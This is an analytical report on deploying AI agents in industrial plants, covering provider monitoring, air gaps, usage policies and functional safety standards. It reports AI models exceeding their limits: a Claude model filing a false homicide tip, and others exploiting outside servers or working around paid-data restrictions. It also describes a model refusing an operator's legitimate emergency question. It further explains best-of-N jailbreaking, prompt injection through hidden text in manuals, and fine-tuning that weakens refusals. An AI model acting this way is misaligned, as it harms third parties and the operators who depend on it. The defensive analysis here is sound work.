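Anthropic's main argument for keeping records is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Software that judges each request separately may miss the success, but software that can compare all 300 can detect that one person is repeatedly asking for the same thing.

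Stolen passwords are another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that criminals have misused business customers' credentials, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. In the resin plant, a thief with an engineer's password might ask how the emergency cooling works. The engineer might ask that too, but probably not at four in the morning along with fifty other questions about parts of the plant they never work on.

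Customers objected that the records would contain their trade secrets. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) describes executives' fears that those secrets would leak to competitors, or that the AI companies would use them to build competing products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers "pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the knowledge they have to reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train their models on business customers' data. Some security experts told Forlini that even without training on the text itself, the companies could learn from how customers work.

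The resin plant has good reason to worry about its recipe. Even if the provider promised not to train on the plant's records, somebody could still steal them from the provider. The promise also would not help a company whose regulator or contracts restrict who may hold its data. Nadella is not neutral, however, because Microsoft sells its own AI services.

An anonymous adviser told Forlini that "the industry at large totally rejected" the rule. Anthropic writes that the companies it worked with generally understood the reasons for the rule, though many found it hard to work with. The adviser probably described the strength of customers' feelings more accurately, because Anthropic offered a different arrangement within three months.

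That arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The Stack reports that Anthropic still requires monitoring. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of records and sends any warnings straight to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic reading the text. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now lists this as a standard arrangement. In the meantime, some customers can use Fable with zero retention, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that live checks and the usage policy still apply to them.

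OpenAI and Anthropic have similar designs, in which the customer holds the records and the provider's software looks for patterns in them. The main difference is that OpenAI also receives a short alert. An air-gapped plant can easily hold the records, which are already on site, but it has no connection to the provider's software. A provider could conceivably supply that software on a disk, but any warnings would still go only to the plant.

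Other customers have turned to open models they can run themselves. Rob Gregory, security chief at the consultancy Optiv, described this to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". The resin plant would gain control of its recipe this way, but it would have to take over whatever checking the provider used to do.

### What the provider's sight is worth

For everyday mistakes, a plant may lose less than one might expect when the provider can't see its agent. Suppose the resin plant uses a hosted model and the provider keeps records for 30 days. The control-room operator asks the agent to lower the temperature by 2 degrees, and the agent raises it by 2. Anyone reading the record could see the mistake, because it contains both the request and the command. But Anthropic describes its monitoring as a search for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities,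 and for signs of stolen credentials. A lost minus sign is neither, so probably no one would read the record until the plant complained.

The provider's advantage is greater with rare faults, because it can compare many customers. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 commands and each plant gives it 20 commands a day. One plant would see the mistake about every 500 days and might dismiss it as chance. A provider serving 1,000 such plants would have about two examples a day. It would still have to look for them, or hear about them from customers, before it could correct the model for everyone. Isolated plants can get some of this benefit by reporting failures to one another or to the provider, but each plant has to recognise the failure first.

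Anthropic's October 2026 report shows that even a provider can take a long time to notice what its own model has done. The company had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect.

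Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The instructions for an agent in a plant could have a similar gap. If they forbid it to change setpoints but don't mention alarm limits, it may raise the limit on an alarm that keeps sounding.

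According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's monitoring had not worked, but the tip did little damage because a filter at the receiving end marked it as spam and no investigator received it.

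Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that a Claude model also submitted forms to another government website, though it should have stopped before submitting them. Bot Mutiny reports that other Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions on paid data. In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

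The company ran the model itself, so it had no customer's privacy to respect and no air gap to cross, yet it took nearly twelve weeks to tell the police. Access to records does little to prevent harm if nobody looks at them in time, although it makes later discovery possible. SecurityWeek describes another case, in which Anthropic identified a January 2026 break-in at an outside system only after coming across a batch of stored transcripts in August.

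Those delays are also longer than 30 days. If the false tip had come from a customer's agent on Anthropic's standard terms, and no software had flagged it, Anthropic would have deleted the conversation in mid-August. An air-gapped plant that keeps its own records for several years could investigate such an event long after a hosted provider had deleted the evidence.

Unlike an automated test on random websites, a factory has people on shift, alarms and a historian, so staff at the resin plant would notice a vessel at the wrong temperature much sooner than 81 days. They might take far longer to notice that the agent had been giving slightly bad maintenance advice.

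### Does an air gap make the agent safe?

Anthropic's decision to cut its tests off from the internet was sensible, because a model that can't reach a police website can't send it a false tip. It is tempting to go further and argue that if a plant is air-gapped, its agent must be safe. That argument depends on three premises:

- No network connects the agent's machines to the outside.
- Without a network connection, nothing harmful can get in and nothing secret can get out.
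- The agent can do harm only if something gets in or out.

Industrial plants are often not truly air-gapped, because most have firewalls instead, which let selected traffic through. The term "on premises" can also mislead buyers. An AWS AI Factory and the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud both run in the customer's building but have outside connections for management. To confirm an air gap, the plant owner has to trace every cable and wireless link to the agent's machines, including any that a supplier uses for maintenance.

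An air gap blocks network traffic, so an intruder in another country can't send commands to the agent, and the agent can't email the recipe to anyone. Data still crosses the gap on USB drives and contractors' laptops, because the plant needs software updates, manuals and repairs.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control network had no internet connection. The worm most likely got in on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. It changed the centrifuges' speed while sending normal readings to their operators.

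Stuxnet was a program, and a plant can scan for malicious programs, but an agent can also be misled by ordinary text. If a supplier's manual contains a hidden sentence telling the reader to raise the reactor's setpoint, a person would ignore it, but a language model may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A virus scanner would probably pass the file because it contains no malicious program.

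Isolation has another weakness if the attacker's tool is an AI agent. Stuxnet's creators had to learn about the target and build that knowledge into the worm beforehand, because they could not count on steering it once it was inside. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI agents found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes. An attacker who got such an agent across the air gap might need to know less about the plant in advance.

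Secrets can leave the same way. If the resin plant sends an integrator a disk of its agent's records to get a fault repaired, the disk will contain much of the recipe.

An agent can cause harm without anything crossing the air gap, and overlooking this is the argument's biggest mistake. When the agent drops a minus sign and heats the reactor, there is no attacker and no leak. The same is true when a model runs a conveyor backwards to clear a jam, as one chose to do in Xia's test. Everything involved is already inside the plant, so the air gap has no effect.

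An air gap makes an agent safer from leaks and remote attacks. If the resin plant's agent only answers questions about the process, losing the recipe may well be the worst thing that could happen, and the air gap greatly reduces that risk. But if the agent can change setpoints, the worst outcome is an accident in the reactor, which can happen without a network connection.

The comparison also assumes that the plant would use the same agent in both cases, which may not be possible. If the gap between hosted and open-weight models were still as wide as in Hofmann and colleagues' small test, moving from a hosted model to a local one would at least double the number of wrong commands. A plant that can afford a sealed copy of a leading provider's model might avoid most of that increase. One that runs a small open-weight model would have to catch the extra errors itself.

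## Usage policies when the provider cannot enforce them

Providers publish rules about what customers may do with their models. A plant owner who runs a model behind an air gap may still have agreed to those rules, but someone other than the provider has to enforce them. Some open-weight models come with no such rules.

### What the policies and licences require

Anthropic has the most detailed rules about physical equipment, and they are recent. In 2025, Anthropic's *usage policy update* limited its requirements for high-risk uses to outputs that reach consumers, which left out an agent inside a factory. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for autonomous physical actions, in effect since 12 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies them when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and the hardware could injure somebody, and it lists industrial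 process equipment among the examples. The plant then has to meet three conditions:

- A qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment stops or holds a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.
- The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, enforces any operating limits, such as a maximum temperature.

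Anthropic exempts monitoring, so a resin plant agent that only explains alarms would not have to meet these conditions. Anthropic also exempts commands that a qualified person reviews before they run. The lost minus sign is a harder case because the control-room operator asked for a change of 2 degrees, but nobody saw the value 82 before the harness wrote it. The operator approved the request but never reviewed the command, so the conditions should apply.

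OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and these areas include critical infrastructure and "product safety components". This is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's rule, which allows unapproved actions as long as somebody can stop the equipment. But OpenAI does not define "human review". A plant owner might argue that an engineer who reads through the night's setpoint changes each morning has reviewed them, but that would be too late for a reactor that can overheat in minutes.

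Neither Anthropic nor Google bars industrial customers. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water treatment, but a waterworks may use Claude to improve its operations. Google's policy for its hosted models, as revised in December 2024, requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as employment and healthcare. The policy does not mention industrial plants.

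Licences for open-weight models vary much more, even between versions of the same model.

| Model | Licence | Restrictions that matter to a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Meta's own, with a use policy | Bans operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery where people could be hurt |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Google's own, with a list of prohibited uses | Bans dangerous and illegal uses; Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely |
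| Gemma 4 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 | None on use |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | Users must obey the law |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets people use, change and share the work for any purpose. Qwen3 is released under this licence, so a waterworks could let it run the pumps without breaking any terms. Using Llama 3 for the same job would probably break Meta's terms. OpenAI's rule about human review applies to its services, so it does not cover a plant that downloads gpt-oss.

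Restrictions can drive customers away without changing what they do. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, raises the concern that people may respond to licences that forbid harmful uses by choosing a more open model, which may be less safe.

A plant owner still has to read the licence. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that open-weight licences are increasingly customised and may limit commercial use, redistribution or the training of competing models. The obligations can also depend on whether a company redistributes the model. The resin plant does not if it retrains a model for its own use, but an integrator that installs the retrained model at ten plants does, which may bring extra duties.

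The published policy may not be the one that binds a particular customer. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners. Klyman's 2024 paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* points out that such private contracts can mislead regulators, who see only the public document. An inspector at a state-owned utility should therefore ask for the contract.

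### How a hosted provider enforces its rules

Suppose the resin plant uses a hosted model, and a contractor there asks it for a program to disable the pumps at a nearby waterworks.

1. The plant owner accepted the provider's policy when it opened the account, so the provider knows which customer is responsible.
2. Software checks the exchange as it happens and may block the answer.
3. If the contractor keeps trying, monitoring software may detect the pattern and alert the provider's staff or the plant owner, depending on the arrangement.
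4. The provider chooses a penalty. Anthropic lists warnings, slower or limited access, suspension and termination.
5. The plant owner can contest the decision. OpenAI, for one, has an appeals process.

Outsiders know little about how often any of this happens. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any reason when they enforced them.

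This process is better at catching forbidden requests than dangerous working conditions. The text shows the contractor's request but not whether a qualified person is near the reactor and able to stop it. Anthropic has to take the plant owner's word for that with or without a connection, so an air gap removes very little enforcement of what may be Anthropic's most important rule for a reactor.

An isolated plant could adopt Anthropic's three conditions as its own, whatever model it runs. It would have to rewrite the condition about losing the connection to Anthropic, because an air-gapped machine never has that connection. A sensible equivalent would require the equipment to hold a safe state when the harness loses contact with the local model.

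### What is left after disconnection

Five substitutes for the provider's enforcement can work without a network. They differ mostly in who would notice a violation.

| Substitute | Who could break it | Who would notice | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | A user who rewords the request; anyone who retrains or replaces the model | Someone who tests the model or reads its records | None, beyond the refusal itself |
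| Filters supplied with the model | An integrator who leaves them out; a user who gets around them | Someone who checks the installation | Whatever the integrator's contract provides |
| Instructions in the system prompt | The model, by ignoring them; anyone who can edit them | Someone who compares the instructions with the agent's actions | None for the model; discipline for an employee |
| Contract terms with audit rights | The plant owner or integrator | An auditor, on the next visit | Damages, or no further updates and support |
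| The plant owner's own rules | Anyone at the plant, including its manager | Colleagues, supervisors, internal auditors | Retraining, loss of access, dismissal |

Of the parts of a usage policy, the model's refusals persist best when the provider cannot enforce the policy, because they are built into the model file. During training, the provider rewards the model for declining certain requests. This changes the model's parameters, which are the same in every copy of the file. Klyman describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice, and how Meta used human feedback to reduce similar risks in Llama 2.

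But the provider decides what the model refuses, with weapons, fraud and abuse in mind. A request to set the reactor to 90 °C looks like ordinary work, and the model has no basis for refusing it unless someone has told it about the alarm at 88 °C. Trained refusals therefore do little to prevent a bad setpoint at the reactor, though they may help protect the waterworks from the contractor.

A provider can also publish a filter as a separate program. Partnership on AI gives the example of Llama Guard, a model Meta released so that developers can check their applications' inputs and outputs. Because the filter is separate, it still works if somebody retrains the main model, but an integrator short of memory on the plant's graphics card can also leave it out, and the agent will appear to work normally.

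The system prompt is the standing text that the harness puts in front of every conversation. Editing it centrally is an efficient way to distribute a policy, since every agent gets the same wording and nobody has to maintain a separate file for each project. Lee describes this as a way to achieve "policy enforcement" across an organisation, but "enforcement" is the wrong word because a system prompt only contains instructions and cannot stop the model from violating them. If the resin plant's prompt forbids setpoints above 82 °C and the model writes 85 anyway, the controller will start heating the vessel towards 85 unless some other software rejects the value.

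The harness Lee recommends also lets people edit its core prompts from a settings screen. That makes the rules easy to inspect, but also easy to change unless the plant restricts access to the screen. An engineer who deletes a line to get through a test may forget to put it back.

Contract terms have little force unless the other party has an interest in enforcing them. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rightsholder, or someone acting for it, can enforce a licence. Klyman found that few people would be paid to enforce licences that forbid harmful uses, and that nobody had yet tested such enforcement legally. Meta is unlikely ever to learn that a particular waterworks runs its pumps with Llama 3, and it could not recall the model file if it did.

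An audit right would give the provider a way to detect violations of its usage policy. A contract for a sealed copy of a proprietary model could allow an auditor to visit once a year and after any injury, read the agent's records on a machine at the plant, and leave with only written findings, so the plant's recipe would stay on site. If the auditor found violations, the provider could refuse to supply the next version or to service the hardware, but the installed copy would keep running. An independent auditor would be better than one from the provider, which has a commercial reason not to examine a paying customer too closely.

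A plant owner using an Apache-licensed model has no contract with the provider beyond the licence, which contains no audit right. The owner can instead include an audit right in its contract with the integrator. That contract should also state who pays when the agent causes damage, because Cooley warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no provider to compensate them for harmful or inaccurate outputs.

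The plant owner's rules are the only substitute for provider enforcement that can cover everything the agent does, since the owner knows the reactor and employs the people who work around it. They are also the easiest to waive, because a manager who wants a batch finished by Friday may have the authority to grant an exception.

### Can a rule have force if nobody outside can observe it?

A sceptic might argue that none of this matters, because a rule that no outsider can check is only a suggestion. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

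1. People follow a rule only if they may be punished for breaking it.
2. They can be punished only if somebody detects the violation.
3. People inside the company can't be relied on to detect violations or punish them.
4. Nobody outside the company can observe an air-gapped agent.

The first premise is too strong. Klyman argues that restrictions in a licence can discourage misuse even without enforcement, because most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. This is plausible for a manufacturer whose lawyers read the licence before anyone installs the model, but less so for an engineer who has never seen the licence and is trying to save a batch during a night shift.

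An auditor can detect violations of a usage policy long after they happen if the agent's records survive. Even a small sample may reveal a habit. If 2% of all commands break a rule, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to about 10%. An occasional audit will therefore probably catch a shift that routinely skips a confirmation step but miss a single night when somebody raised an alarm limit.

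Plants already have an answer to the third premise. Before anybody welds near the resin reactor, a supervisor tests the air for flammable vapour, checks that the pipes are isolated and signs a permit. No outsider watches, but the welders follow the rule partly because a fire would hurt them first, and internal auditors later check the permits. This does not always work, since everyone involved is under the same pressure to keep the plant running, but it works often enough that plants rely on it to protect their employees' lives.

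The fourth premise is wrong because an air gap blocks data but doesn't keep an insurer's engineer or a government inspector from visiting the plant. An insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover, and an inspector may be able to shut the plant down, which are heavier penalties than losing access to an AI system.

The strongest objection to relying on visiting inspectors is that they come to inspect physical hazards, such as a thinning vessel wall or an untested relief valve. They may never ask to see a prompt, and might not know how to assess one. This is a serious weakness, and a plant owner can only partly make up for it by choosing rules that inspectors can check. Checking "The agent must not give reckless advice" requires reading conversations. But even an inspector who has never used a language model could check "The agent must not set the reactor above 82 °C" in the historian, provided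 that it records which commands came from the agent. Rules about setpoints, alarm limits and signatures will therefore matter more in an isolated plant than rules about what people may ask.

### A refusal during an upset

When a process leaves its normal range, engineers call it an upset. Suppose the resin plant's cooling valve sticks, and the vessel is at 86 °C and warming by 5 °C a minute. The control-room operator wants to drain the batch into a tank of cold water, but an interlock (logic that blocks an action until certain conditions hold) keeps the drain valve shut. The plant's emergency procedure allows a bypass in this situation if the shift supervisor agrees. The operator can't remember the steps and asks the agent how to bypass the interlock.

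The model refuses because the request resembles sabotage. The operator explains the emergency and tries again, then tries a third time. When the operator first asked, the vessel was 108 seconds from reaching 95 °C, the temperature at which the safety instrumented system acts. If the two extra attempts take 20 seconds each, they use up more than a third of that time, and the vessel warms by another 3.3 °C.

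Making the model more obedient would be risky, because the same question might come from an angry contractor, or from an operator who is about to make things worse by defeating a protection that is working properly. The model has only the text to go on, while the plant has better information, including who is logged in, what the temperature is and whether the supervisor has agreed.

If a hosted model refused questions a customer needed answered, the customer could ask the provider for help. Anthropic has programmes through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, though it lists none for process plants. An isolated plant has to solve the problem itself, and should do so before an upset occurs. Its engineers can ask the model a list of emergency questions and record which ones it refuses. They can then change the system prompt or choose a different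 model, and test again.

No emergency procedure should depend on the agent's answer. The bypass steps should be printed on a card beside the screen, and the operator should be able to open the drain valve without the agent. If the agent refused to help, the operator would then be irritated for only a few seconds.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular job. Xia's results give operators of isolated plants good reason to try it, but Partnership on AI notes that fine-tuning can make a model either safer or less safe.

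Suppose the resin plant collects 2,000 requests from past shifts, each paired with the correct tool call, and fine-tunes a Qwen model on them. In every example, the model does what it is asked. Training on them makes the model more likely to comply, and no example rewards refusing. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023, using Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone could weaken a model's refusals.

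A plant's engineers might test a new model on 50 ordinary commands and install it because it gets 49 right, while the old model got 45. If they had also tried 50 requests that the model should refuse, such as silencing an alarm without a reason, they might have found that the old model refused 47 and the new one refused only 30. The engineers did not mean to remove a safeguard, and if the model has an Apache licence, they have not broken its terms either.

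Partnership on AI recommends that policies address reckless use as well as deliberate misuse. Fine-tuning a model without checking that it still refuses forbidden requests is a clear example of reckless use. Preventing this takes little work. The engineers can add examples of proper refusals to the training data and test the model on the same list of forbidden requests before and after fine-tuning. They should keep the original model file in case the results get worse. The integrator may also have fine-tuned the model before delivering it, so the plant owner should ask for its history. Cooley recommends the same check for any model that has passed through an intermediary.

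### A usage policy for the resin plant

The plant owner's policy should be short enough for a control-room operator to remember. For an agent that may answer questions and, with confirmation, change one setpoint, the policy could read as follows:

| Clause | Wording for the resin plant |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | The agent may explain alarms and manuals, read the historian, and propose a reactor setpoint from 76 to 82 °C. The control-room operator must see the old and new values and confirm the change before the harness sends it. |
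| Forbidden actions | Everything else. In particular, nobody may use the agent to change an alarm limit, load a controller program, or alter or bypass any part of the safety instrumented system. |
| Named owner | The process engineer, by name, with a named deputy on every shift. Either may switch the agent off, and so may any control-room operator, without asking. |
| Exceptions | In writing, for one task on one shift, signed by the process engineer and the shift supervisor. No exceptions for the safety instrumented system. During an upset, the agent may only answer questions. |
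| Review | Each month, the process engineer compares 100 of the agent's commands with the historian. Each year, and after any change to the model or its system prompt, someone from outside the production department checks the policy and the exceptions. |

Checking the temperature range alone would not catch the lost minus sign, because 82 °C is within the range. The operator has to see "80 to 82" on the screen and remember asking for 78.

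The "everything else" clause closes the sort of gap that let Claude submit the false police tip. It will also annoy people, because the agent will eventually be able to do something useful that nobody listed. The exceptions clause gives them a legitimate way to ask for it. If the same exception comes up every week, the process engineer should either add the task to the permitted list or find out why the shift keeps needing it.

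The process engineer signs the exceptions, so he or she should not be the only reviewer. The annual reviewer should start with the signed exceptions and check whether the agent's commands stayed within what each one allowed during the shift it covered.

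## Functional safety: why the agent cannot be the safeguard

The resin plant's policy forbids using the agent on the safety instrumented system, but people break policies, and software that enforces limits can have bugs. Process plants had the same problem with ordinary controllers long before AI. Their engineers assume the control system will sometimes fail, estimate how often, and add enough separate protection that the failures rarely hurt anyone. This works even if nobody understands why a controller failed, which makes it attractive for a plant whose agent nobody can fully explain.

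Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. It includes the automatic shutdown at 95 °C but not a concrete wall around the vessel, which holds back a spill without having to detect anything. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern the field. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, covers all industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university textbook chapter, describes IEC 61508 as the manufacturers' standard and IEC 61511 as the end users' standard.

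### From a hazard to a safety function

IEC 61508 organises the work into a safety life cycle of 16 phases, from the first concept to the day the plant closes. For the resin reactor, the main steps would be these:

1. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff look for hazards, often in a workshop called a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). They go through the plant section by section and combine each property of the process with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More temperature" leads them to ask what could overheat the vessel, what would happen then, and what already guards against it.
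2. They compare the risk of each dangerous event with the risk the company tolerates.
3. If the risk is too high, they divide the necessary reduction among protection layers, which are independent barriers that can each stop the accident alone. One layer might be a relief valve. Another might be a safety function, meaning a specified automatic action against one hazardous event. Here, the safety function shuts off the feed and opens the emergency cooling line at 95 °C.
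4. They write down exactly what the safety function must do and how reliably, then build it and test it against that document.
5. For as long as the plant runs, its staff test the function at regular intervals, record every failure and check that the reliability is still good enough. Anyone who wants to modify the function has to return to the appropriate earlier phase.

Lundteigen writes that the plant owner is responsible for every phase, although it often hires an integrator or engineering company for the earlier ones. The AI model's provider has no role in any phase, so an air gap does not weaken this form of oversight.

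### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work, with 4 the strictest. If the process needs the function less than once a year on average, engineers measure reliability by the probability that the function fails when needed. If the process needs it once a year or more, or the function runs continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. Each range below includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

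| SIL | Low demand: probability of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Average years between dangerous failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

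Safety functions fail in two ways. One is random hardware failure, when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of many similar parts. Suppose thermometers of a certain type fail dangerously once in 50 years on average, and the plant tests its thermometer every year. A failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the thermometer is broken at any given moment is about 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100.

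A systematic failure is caused by a flaw in a design, procedure or document, and it will recur until somebody corrects the flaw. A program that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius will do so every time, and so will a second copy of it. Records of past failures are a poor guide to such errors. Besides a low failure rate, the standards therefore require reviews, design methods and tests that become stricter with each higher SIL.

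A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to one safety function, so a "SIL 3 agent" would make no sense. A vendor might still sell a language model on SIL-rated hardware. The draft scope of the next IEC 61508, which BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, allows SILs to apply to hardware that runs any class of AI. Such a rating would show that the computer is reliable, but not that the model's answers are correct.

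### Why a language model fits badly

An engineer can specify the resin plant's safety function in one sentence and test every part of it. A language model has no such specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that in machine learning the choice of training data takes the place of a specification. As a result, nobody can trace a particular behaviour back to a particular requirement. Correcting a behaviour is also risky, because training data added to reduce one risk can interfere with the measures against others.

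The agent's output can also vary. Removing the variation would make errors easier to investigate afterwards, but it would not solve much, because a repeatable wrong answer can still overheat a reactor. When Vyas and Mercangöz set their models' randomness to zero, the models still sometimes disregarded instructions.

There is no accepted way to derive a failure rate for an AI model. Testing can put a limit on its probability of failure only if the test upsets are a fair sample of the ones it will meet. If they are, and the model handles *n* of them without a mistake, an engineer can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below the highest probability SIL 2 allows would take 300 clean runs, and SIL 3 would take 3,000. At the 52 seconds per run that Vyas, Gill and colleagues measured on their simulated reactor, 3,000 runs would take less than two days.

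A fair sample is hard to get. TR 5469 accepts that testers can calculate a confidence interval of this kind, but only if the test data resemble real operation closely enough, and it rules out any hard upper limit on the error rate. Simulations cover only the upsets that somebody thought of. GPT-4o failed most of the exceptions in Xia's test, but it would have scored perfectly on a test made up of routine cases. Any test result would also stop being valid whenever somebody changed the model or its system prompt.

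CISA and its partner agencies concluded in 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They doubted that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and warned that it can give operators plausible but false information. Deciding whether to shut down the reactor is clearly a safety decision, while suggesting that somebody clean the cooling jacket is not. The agent's role is harder to classify when a control-room operator sees 94 °C on the screen and asks it whether the thermometer is broken. The operator formally chooses what to do next, but if the agent's answer determines that choice, the agent has in effect made a safety decision.

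There are two good arguments against excluding language models altogether. The first is historical. Lundteigen recounts that when PLCs arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Relays were easier to understand, software faults could stay hidden for years, and anyone who changed the program could introduce new ones. Engineers eventually developed methods that made PLCs acceptable, and they may do the same for language models. But nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters the way an engineer can read a PLC's program, line by line.

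Plants' trust in their operators does not justify using an agent as a safeguard, even though operators are also unpredictable and have no specification. Safety engineers commonly assume that an operator will respond correctly to a clear alarm nine times out of ten, but that figure rests on decades of experience with trained people doing simple, rehearsed tasks. An agent that writes setpoints also cannot protect the plant from its own mistakes. A second agent with its own thermometer and a single task would avoid that problem, and a plant owner might try to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10 for it, just short of SIL 1, where IEC 61508 begins to apply. The owner would still need evidence for the claim, and a few lines of ordinary logic connected to the same thermometer would be cheaper and far easier to justify.

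### Where the standards on AI stand

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and barely mentions AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, summarises the software part, IEC 61508-3, as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. That summary is broader than the entry itself, which is a row titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques and so concerns only AI that corrects faults in a safety system. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review.

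A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. The final vote on its general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). Voting on the software part closed the same day. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. IEC 61511 is not changing yet. The set IEC sells as *Functional safety* (2026) still contains the main part from 2016, as amended in 2017.

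The new edition uses the three classes of AI technology described in TR 5469. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing standards. Class II requires additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. The 2025 draft of the general part applied to Class I, and to Class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to Class III software. The draft scope of BSI's software part mentioned Class III in a sentence too garbled to interpret, so the published text will need careful reading.

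TR 5469 does not assign language models to a class, though it expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. A general-purpose model that anyone may ask anything looks like Class III. The report also grades AI by how it is used:

- Level A is AI inside a safety-related system.
- Level B is AI that helps engineers develop one.
- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the process needs it.
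- Level D is AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on it.

An agent that writes the reactor's setpoint is at Level C. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for Class III technology at Levels A to C, so a plant owner has no recognised way to show that such an agent is itself safe. The owner can instead leave the agent unproven and surround it with conventional protection, which TR 5469 also covers.

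TS 22440 is supposed to turn this guidance into requirements. The German standards institute DIN describes the first part as covering AI within safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI that helps design and verify safety functions. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. In the meantime, developers have to make their own case that their systems are safe. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes a gap between how people build AI and the methods in conventional safety standards, and finds no generally agreed norms for good practice.

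The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", rather than certify the components themselves. This rule could apply if the resin plant bought an AI device that stops the stirrer when somebody opens the lid. It would not apply to an agent that only adjusts the temperature, because that agent performs no safety function. Manufacturers may also dispute whether a model "evolves" if its parameters stay fixed after installation.

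### A layer-of-protection calculation for the reactor

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a common way to work out how reliable a safety function has to be. The engineer multiplies the number of dangerous upsets a year by the probability that each protection layer fails. The result must not exceed the accident rate the company tolerates:

upsets per year × P(operator fails) × P(relief valve fails) × P(safety function fails) ≤ tolerable accidents per year

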